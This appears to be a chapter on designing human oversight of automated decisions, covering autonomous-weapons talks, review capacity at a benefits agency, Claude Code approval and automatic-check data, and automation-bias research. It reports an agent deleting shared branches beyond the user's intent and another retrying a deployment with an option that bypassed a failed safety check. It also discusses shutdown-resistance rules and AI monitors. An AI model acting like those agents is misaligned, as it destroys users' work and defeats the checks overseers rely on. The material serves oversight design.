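The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wanted a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Agence France-Presse reported in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks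 aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters, but says only a little over 70 had indicated they were ready to move forward with negotiations. The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument, which it said states could adopt and update faster than a treaty.

The convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, whatever the majority wants. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, details how the text changed on the last night, though his judgements are partisan because he writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate"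 had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The conference agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, but left open whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively. The deadline is two years away, rather than the five the United States had proposed. But Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028, and the mandate no longer requires the instrument to prohibit or restrict anything.

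Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Willing states could agree on a treaty there without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined. In the meantime, the laws of war still apply to these weapons, but each country's military largely decides how much a missile crew must know before it fires, and over what area and for how long a weapon may select its own targets.

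## Placing people where they can still stop a decision

The Patriot crews could hold their fire, but they had little time to decide and little evidence that they should. Most organisations have more freedom than an air defence battery to choose when a person first sees a decision. They can require approval before the system acts, have someone supervise the system while it acts, delay the decision before it takes effect, or have someone review it afterwards.

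### The time a person has

A power to refuse works only if people can finish using it before the damage becomes permanent:

time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Suppose the benefits agency wrongly stops a payment to a family that has enough money to eat for six days. The mother takes a day to notice that the payment is missing, and a caseworker needs two more days to confirm that the family is entitled to it. If the payment system then takes four days to send the money, it arrives on the seventh day, which is too late. An emergency payment that takes one day would arrive on the fourth day, with no change in the caseworker's judgement. An agency that adds up its own delays in this way may find that its slowest step is the post or the bank transfer.

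The agency can also delay irreversible harm, which often comes some time after a decision takes effect. Savings, a backup copy or a grace period all add time. The EDPS considers oversight most consequential while an operator can still intervene before the system's output takes effect. That is the only chance to prevent harm from a missile, but after a decision about a benefit payment, people can still prevent the worst harm until the family runs out of money.

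### Before, during or after

If a person has to approve each decision, the system waits, so in principle the reviewer can take as long as the case needs. Approval can catch any bad decision that someone can recognise from the evidence at hand. It takes staff time on every decision and delays everyone affected. It fails when the queue grows and reviewers speed up to clear it. It also covers only the decisions that reach the reviewer. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives the example of social network moderators. Before they see any posts, software has already decided which ones look suspicious and which of those to remove without asking anyone.

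Supervision takes less staff time per decision because one person can watch many. A supervisor may also notice things that no single file shows, such as a sudden doubling in the number of stopped payments. But the system acts without waiting for the supervisor, so all three steps have to fit into the time available. The EDPS describes two failures. In 2016 a Tesla in autopilot mode did not detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. In the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. The pilots had too little training and information about it, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots could feel that something was wrong, so their main difficulty was probably the lack of a quick way to work out what was happening and what to do about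 it.

With a delay, the system decides now but the decision takes effect later. This leaves time to correct mistakes that come to light only when somebody outside the organisation learns of the decision, such as another woman's wages in the mother's file. Waiting does little harm when the decision is about a benefit payment, but delaying an ambulance could kill someone. A delay doesn't help if nobody uses it to check the decision. If the agency waits 30 days without telling the household, for example, the household has no chance to point out the mistake before the decision takes effect.

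Reviewing decisions afterwards usually takes the least work, because the reviewer can take a sample and can see the outcomes. It is also the best way to find patterns across cases. But unless somebody can still reverse the decisions, it helps only people whose cases are decided later.

### How many reviewers the benefits agency needs

At the benefits agency, a useful review takes about ten minutes, long enough to read the file and make a phone call. Reviewing 10,000 proposals a month would therefore take about 1,670 hours. If a full-time reviewer has 150 hours a month for casework, the agency needs about eleven reviewers.

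Suppose two caseworkers have 300 hours between them each month to review 10,000 proposed decisions. That leaves 1 minute 48 seconds per case, which is too short for a phone call. If they still keep up with the queue, their manager should worry that they may be barely reading the files, since one caseworker who spends eight seconds on each can clear the whole month's proposals in about 22 hours.

A monthly average can also hide a peak. If the software delivers all 10,000 proposals five working days before the payments are due, the agency needs about 48 reviewers that week, assuming seven-hour days.

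Clyde argues that an organisation with enough workers to review decisions faithfully would not need automation, since those workers could make the decisions themselves. That is true when a proper review takes as long as making the decision. But if the agency needs two hours to investigate a household from scratch, 10,000 investigations would take 133 people, and the agency would first have to find these households among all those that receive benefits. Eleven reviewers would cost much less. Clyde also expects companies to minimise human oversight whenever they can. This is a more serious worry, because an agency that bought software to save on staff will be reluctant to hire eleven people to check it.

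Two reviewers can still do useful work if the agency changes what reaches them.

| Arrangement | Cases a person examines each month | Time per case | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every proposal | 10,000 | Under 2 minutes | Reviewers can't check anything outside the file |
| Review only households with disordered paperwork | 1,000 | 18 minutes | Nobody checks the other 9,000, which include 30 wrongful stops |
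| Slow the software down | 1,800 | 10 minutes | 8,200 proposals wait |
| Delay every stop by 30 days and review objections | 1,000, if that many households object | 18 minutes | Some wrongly flagged households never object |
| Let the software cut a payment by at most a tenth, and leave full stops to people | As many full stops as reviewers can investigate | 10 minutes or more | Some households wrongly lose a tenth for a while |

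Reviewing only some cases is efficient, but the agency has to know which kinds of cases are likely to contain errors. Those may also change, for instance when a new employer starts filing wage reports late. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on a random sample of the cases they would otherwise skip.

Slowing the software down gives up more benefit than the harm it avoids. Under the values assumed earlier, a wrongful stop loses 100 units and a justified one gains 5. Compared with letting the 8,200 waiting proposals through unchecked, holding them back avoids about 24,600 units of harm but gives up about 39,800 units of benefit. An agency might still accept this loss if it regards the harm as intolerable, and it could reduce the loss by dealing with the largest overpayments first.

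A 30-day delay protects a family only if payments continue in the meantime. If the agency stops the money at once and promises to refund it within 30 days, it can reverse the decision in its accounts, but the family will still have gone without food. Continuing payments during the delay costs the agency one more payment to most of the 9,700 households it was right to flag. The delay also helps reviewers find mistakes, because households that are entitled to the money have a strong reason to object. But most of the wrongful stops fall on people who have trouble with forms, and they may also have trouble answering official letters.

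Unlike the other arrangements, narrowing what the software may decide does not rely on anyone catching the error. A family that wrongly loses a tenth of its payment for a month has a legitimate complaint, but can probably still buy food. The agency would save less money this way.

The agency can combine these methods. Its two reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the 1,000 households with disordered paperwork, which would take about 167 hours. The remaining 133 hours would cover about 800 objections from the other 9,000 households, who should find it easier to show that the software was wrong because their records are tidier. This seems the best use of two people. But to keep within the limit of ten wrongful stops a month, they could miss only ten of the software's 300 wrongful stops, so the agency would probably have to narrow the software's task as well.

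### Approval requests in AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, choosing each step based on earlier results. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software. It can read a project's files, change them and run commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve commands and file changes.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

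To test whether users would catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

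The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own work might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic published the results to justify making an automatic check the default. Even so, 13.6% is a very low detection rate. In the benefits example, review did more harm than good at detection rates below about 25%, although the harms and benefits of review are different in software development.

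Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably reflect taste, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, but it does suggest that they read them. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, and users can approve or reject it in one decision before the agent has done anything. This makes plan approval a good point for human review, as long as nobody treats it as approval of every command that follows.

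As users gain experience with AI agents, they tend to move from approving each action to supervising the agent as it works. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study carried by The Greek Courier, measured this shift. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%, Blockchain News reports. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting they never liked.

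Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* links the interruptions to moments when something seems unusual. Experienced users may well be better at spotting when an agent has misunderstood its task, which is hard to tell from a single command. But users who approve fewer actions in advance also have more actions left to interrupt. The figures are override rates, so they don't show what share of harmful actions users caught.

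Supervision also requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a summary of the study. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four sessions at once under the automatic check and looking in when necessary. Kai returns to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams. This boundary is sensible because colleagues have not agreed to bear the risk.

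### An agent that deleted shared work

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did something users had not intended. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and developers keep branches both on their own computers and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

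Anthropic does not say whether this user had approval requests switched on. If so, the user would have seen the proposed delete command, but to refuse it for the right reason, they would have had to work out which branches the pattern matched and realise that these were on the server. Otherwise, they might have learned of the deletion only when the agent reported that it had finished. A stop button would hardly have helped, because deleting a branch takes only a moment, so the user's best hope would have been that a colleague had a copy.

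Nothing in this case suggests a hidden goal. Anthropic attributes it to an overeager model that took a vague instruction further than the user wanted. The user had almost no time to act between the command and the loss. If the server had kept deleted branches for 30 days, the user could have restored them during that time.

Claude Code already applies this principle to some actions. Under the automatic check, it can read files freely. It can also edit files inside the project without a separate check, because users can review the edits through version control, which records earlier versions. Commands that could do damage outside the project get more scrutiny. Sorting actions by whether people can undo them uses their attention better than asking them about every action, provided somebody has tested that the undo works.

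### Ways to stop an agent

Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. The models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must count any violation of the code as a failure, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. A model that can finish a task only by working around a rule must therefore leave the task unfinished.

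In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent was trying to deploy software when a safety check failed. The agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. If success means getting the software deployed, this was good problem-solving, but under Microsoft's draft it would count as a failure even if the software then worked perfectly.

Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the draft also forbids models from hiding their reasoning. The draft's general rules take precedence over users' preferences and particular tasks. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*, quotes a rule against models evading control in ways that prevent authorised people or systems from reliably directing, changing or shutting them down. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) had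 already defined loss of control in much the same terms that February.

These are good rules, but a model trained on them may learn a slightly different objective from the one they specify. It might accept shutdown in situations like those in its training but not in others. There is no record yet of how models trained on the code behave, because Microsoft intends it to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

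An operator therefore also needs ways to stop an agent without its cooperation. The operator can end the program, revoke its passwords or cut its network connection, ideally from a computer that the agent cannot reach. These measures would work even on an agent that had learned the wrong objective, as long as it could not interfere with them.

Some stops can be automatic. If Claude Code's check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. If there is no user to ask, the program ends. This cuts the time to notice a problem to almost zero. But the rule responds only to repeated blocked attempts, so it doesn't protect against a single harmful action that the check lets through.

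Stopping also has to leave things in a safe state. If an agent is halfway through reorganising a database, an abrupt stop may leave some records in the old form and some in the new. Designers can divide such work into steps that either finish completely or have no effect, so that a supervisor can stop the agent without worrying that this will make matters worse.

### Using one AI to check another

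Because people can't examine every action, developers increasingly have a second AI system check what an agent is about to do. This system allows routine actions, blocks dangerous ones and refers some to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check would have allowed. The check's performance did not decline as sessions grew longer.

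Results from ordinary use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

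In an earlier, smaller test, the check missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly counted something resembling approval as the user's consent to that action.

People who rely on a checking system therefore need to know somewhat less about the agent's objectives, but they also need to know what the check responds to. That is probably easier to find out, because the check has a narrow task and an organisation can measure its detection and false rejection rates by planting dangerous and harmless actions. It is much harder to write the same kind of test for an agent that may do almost anything on a computer.

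The agent and the check may still make the same mistakes if they come from similar models. Their agreement then adds little assurance, as with the Patriot units that confirmed each other's error. Because reviewers see only the actions that the check stops, they miss any that it wrongly allows, and they can't tell from their own experience that anything is missing. An organisation can reduce this risk by also sending them a random sample of the actions the check allowed.

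Catching 89% is also not enough for every purpose. If the benefits agency had a check that caught 89% of wrongful stops, 33 households a month would still wrongly lose their income, more than three times the agency's limit. Anthropic itself recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

British data protection law may eventually require more of such arrangements when agents handle personal data. In October 2026 the ICO asked developers and users of agents for evidence on six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. The answers will inform a statutory code, according to Rijo (2026), *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

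A good check could at least reduce the number of requests that reach people, giving them time to consider each one. But they need more than time, since Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before dozens of requests could have worn down their attention.

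## Preparing reviewers to disagree with the machine

More time doesn't help reviewers who use it to find reasons for agreeing with the software. They show automation bias, the over-reliance on a machine's output that overseers should stay aware of under the AI Act. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into two classes. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, as the caseworker did when confirming a stop because the file credited a mother with another woman's wages. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, as a doctor might when the hospital's algorithm gives a very sick patient a low score. Most experiments study errors of commission, probably because it is easy to plant wrong advice and count who follows it.

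### What people do with wrong advice

Most recent experiments come from medicine. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, gave radiology residents breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was correct and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Residents early in their training did much worse with wrong estimates, while advanced residents' performance was stable.

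In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study published the same month, the participants were mostly nurses. They reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A manager therefore can't assume that caseworkers who express doubts about the software will act on those doubts.

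In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined what makes physicians give up a correct answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each question, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system built on a language model, and the passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

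The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 such cases where none of the cited passages seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the experimenters did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

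Trusting answers that appeared to have support was reasonable on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support in a citation and on 65.8% of the others. But an organisation employs reviewers for the cases where that trust is misplaced. A cited passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and a busy reader can easily miss this.

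Pathologists were much harder to mislead in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial. The AI model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which they were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%.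 After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

An older experiment found the largest effect. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

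| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. The system was simulated, and radiologists would presumably stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often.

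### Advice that is unfair

Unfair recommendations, like the lender's borderline rejections, may look sensible individually. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals would correct such recommendations. They published the study as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A shorter paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the experiment.

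The team first recruited 528 "applicants" in Italy and Germany, who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. It then trained AI models to predict how well applicants would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models left out both. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants, using a fair model, a generic model or no AI. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. The experimenters told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

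The professionals followed the fair model no more than the generic one. They favoured women without AI, lost this preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The software's bias still affected whom they chose, but an organisation could conclude from so much disagreement that its reviewers were independent. In later interviews, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the software.

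### Where staff resisted wrong scores

Real work at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives a more encouraging result. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from public records. If the model predicts a high enough risk that a child will be placed outside the home, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

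For a time, a technical fault made database queries wrongly return zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Because the county was open about the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the score staff saw with the one they should have seen. Staff followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Their decisions had changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

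Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so this was a fairly mild test. The scores were also wrong only in the sense that they differed from what the model would have calculated from correct data. Staff compensated for bad inputs, but we can't tell from this result whether they would have noticed if the model had been predicting the wrong thing.

### Why some reviewers caught the errors

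| Setting | What people had besides the advice | What they did when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | The image, after ten correct suggestions in a row | Mostly rated the image wrongly |
| Skin questions, with a citation that seemed to support the advice | Their own earlier answer | Kept a correct answer in 8 of 23 cases |
| Skin questions, without such a citation | Their own earlier answer, and a visible lack of support for the advice | Kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases |
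| Lung pathology | Specialist training and the case material | Seldom came to harm by adopting it |
| Child-protection hotline | The caller's account and the family's records | Followed it less often than correct advice |

The hotline staff had evidence independent of the score. They heard the caller, and they could look up records that the software had wrongly read as zeros. The caseworker who confirmed the mother's stop had only a file that repeated the software's mistake.

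Such evidence also has to be easy to use. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify independently. This may help explain why radiologists did so badly with the mammograms even though they could see every image. Adjacent BI-RADS categories are not sharply separated, so a suggestion one category away from the correct one may still look plausible.

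The error rate alone doesn't explain the results. The pathologists resisted wrong predictions well, although only 2.3% of the model's predictions were wrong and such rare errors might have made them careless. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though 30% of the later ones in their experiment were wrong. The benefits software's error rate of 3% is close to that of the pathologists' model, but the caseworkers have much less to check its proposals against.

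### Skill, blame and managers

Even a reviewer who is willing to disagree may lack the skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony of having people check a system meant to outperform them. The operator can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes, in a passage quoted by the EDPS, that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Automation also removes the routine work that kept operators in practice, as the fall in doctors' detection rates during colonoscopies without AI suggests. The EDPS cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its pilots relied on automated systems they did not understand well enough, and could not respond effectively when those systems failed.

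Fear of blame can stop people from correcting a mistake they recognise. In many US states, judges who decide on bail see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, and some also see a recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the recommendation.

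Public scrutiny can also make judges follow harsh advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the election. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial changed little.

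The incentives at the benefits agency are similarly lopsided. If a caseworker rejects a justified stop to a family's payments, an auditor can find the overpayment and trace it to her. If she confirms a wrongful stop, she can say she followed the software, and she may never hear what happened to the family.

Managers can make reviewers less likely to correct automated decisions. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt system compared tax records with the income that people on benefits had reported and sent out debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In the Polish employment offices where staff rarely corrected the software's profiles, some local managers discouraged or prohibited corrections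 because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Heavy workloads also contributed in Poland, but hiring more staff would not have solved the problem where managers prohibited corrections.

### Reviewers who reject good decisions

People can also reject an algorithm's advice too often. Some ignore it after seeing the algorithm make mistakes, even if the algorithm is still more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most professionals would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time.

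The most discouraging evidence comes from bail decisions in one US city. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges improved on an algorithm when they overrode it. Nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have misbehaved if released, so they developed a method that allows for the missing outcomes. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

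Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency reject stops at random, 5% of the wrongful ones and 5% of the justified ones. With the costs assumed earlier, they would prevent 0.15 units of harm per decision, but lose 0.24 in benefits and use 0.5 in working time. The agency would be about 0.59 units per decision better off without their review.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to very striking events. Hotline staff in Allegheny County also had information of their own. Reviewers therefore have a good reason to reject a proposal when the software lacked or misread a specific fact. A general feeling that the household seems honest is a much weaker reason, as is alarm about a recent scandal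 in the news.

The judges' results are a good reason to choose reviewers carefully, and to move people to other work if their rejections are no better than chance. They don't show that the agency should take the power to override away from everyone, because it would then also lose the overrides of the minority who use that power well.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before they see the system's, where time allows. This gives them something to compare the advice with and leaves a record of how often they change their minds. But they may still abandon a correct judgement. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, and most of those who had been right abandoned their correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

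In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after making their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% on average and those who saw it afterwards 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. But the AI alone scored about as well as either group, so following it more closely was usually a good idea. The trial did not test which order helps physicians resist wrong advice.

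It also unexpectedly suggested that the physicians' answers influenced the AI system's analysis. The physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen any physician's answer, its analysis included all three only 3% of the time. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the reviewer and the system from seeing each other's answers until both are final.

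Judging a case before knowing the software's advice is harder to arrange at the benefits agency, because a caseworker receives only files for which the software has proposed stopping benefits. The agency could mix in files that the software had not flagged, but it would need many of them to make her uncertain, and each takes time to review. It would take less time to show her the evidence of the household's current income first, and the software's reasons only after she has written down what that evidence shows.

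### Showing uncertainty

A warning that a particular recommendation may be wrong can help reviewers decide where to spend their time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

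In the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians, which had a similar design, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. If the harm was about as large in this trial, the warnings offset roughly half of it. The comparison is rough because the physicians and the AI model were different.

The ratings came from three other language models, each from a different family, so they didn't rely on ChatGPT to detect its own mistakes. But the other models may make the same mistakes, and a green light could make a wrong recommendation even more convincing. For the benefits agency, a simple check for two people with the same name in the tax records might be more useful than another model's rating.

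### When explanations help

Explanations have a mixed record. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily interpreted explanation. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which heatmaps on medical images made radiologists defer faster to correct and incorrect diagnoses alike. They also cite a study in which people trusted a language model's answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones.

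Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people value explanations most when the task is difficult, the explanation is simple and they have something to gain, such as money. Under those conditions, well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. But the clinicians who chose antidepressants also had simple explanations, so simplicity isn't enough.

Whether an explanation helps reviewers probably depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check. If the explanation is "Wages of €1,900 from a bakery in March, according to the tax office", a caseworker can phone the bakery and find out that it employs a different woman. "High risk, mainly because of household data" gives her nothing to check, but may still reassure her that the decision is well founded.

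Explanations can also expose a fault without stopping its effects. Users of the generic model in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see that it gave men a higher grade for being men. An organisation that knows its software does this should change the software rather than expect each reviewer to discount the grade.

### Training on real errors

General courses on AI seem to offer too little protection, since planted errors still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

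Training on actual failures is more promising. The EDPS refers to research showing that experiencing a system's failures directly during training can reduce automation bias, and recommends teaching operators how to respond to the most common failures. Dratsch and colleagues in effect did the opposite by beginning with ten correct suggestions, much like many product demonstrations.

But showing trainees only failures could produce algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake. That would be useful if caseworkers became suspicious only of stops based on disordered paperwork, but harmful if they came to distrust the software in general. A good training set therefore mixes correct and incorrect proposals, and trainees learn after each one whether they were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI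 interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases once they are at work.

### Authority and protection

The evidence on authority comes mostly from case histories, because fear of a manager is hard to vary in an experiment. The EDPS wants operators to be able to override a system without fear of explicit or implicit consequences. In the Polish offices, formal authority to override was of little use because managers forbade staff to use it. Requiring a second signature doesn't necessarily deter overrides, since hotline staff in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

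Even when reviewers are protected from penalty, someone should still examine their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The example of judges facing re-election suggests that it matters what people are held accountable for. Voters can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when someone spends months in jail for no good reason. Reviewers who must justify confirming a decision as well as rejecting one have less reason to favour the option that looks safer.

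### The reviewer's post at the benefits agency

The EDPS expects operators to have the expertise their field requires, intentions that fit the purpose of oversight, and the power to act on their judgement. For the benefits agency, a job specification could read as follows:

- **Purpose.** The reviewer's task is to prevent households that are entitled to benefits from losing them, without leaving unjustified payments in place. The agency sets no target for the number of proposals she confirms.
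- **Expertise.** She knows the rules on entitlement and has investigated claims from scratch. She continues to investigate a few each month without seeing the software's proposal, in working time that the agency sets aside for this.
- **Training.** Before she starts, she works through past proposals whose correct outcome the agency has established, including wrongful stops caused by disordered paperwork and mistaken identity. She repeats this when the software or its data change.
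- **Information.** She sees the evidence of current income, with its source and date, before the software's reasons. She may phone the household and the employer.
- **Grounds.** Written guidance tells her to reject a stop when the software lacked or misread a relevant fact, or when the evidence does not establish that entitlement has ended. Missing paperwork is a reason to ask for it, and does not show that the household has other income.
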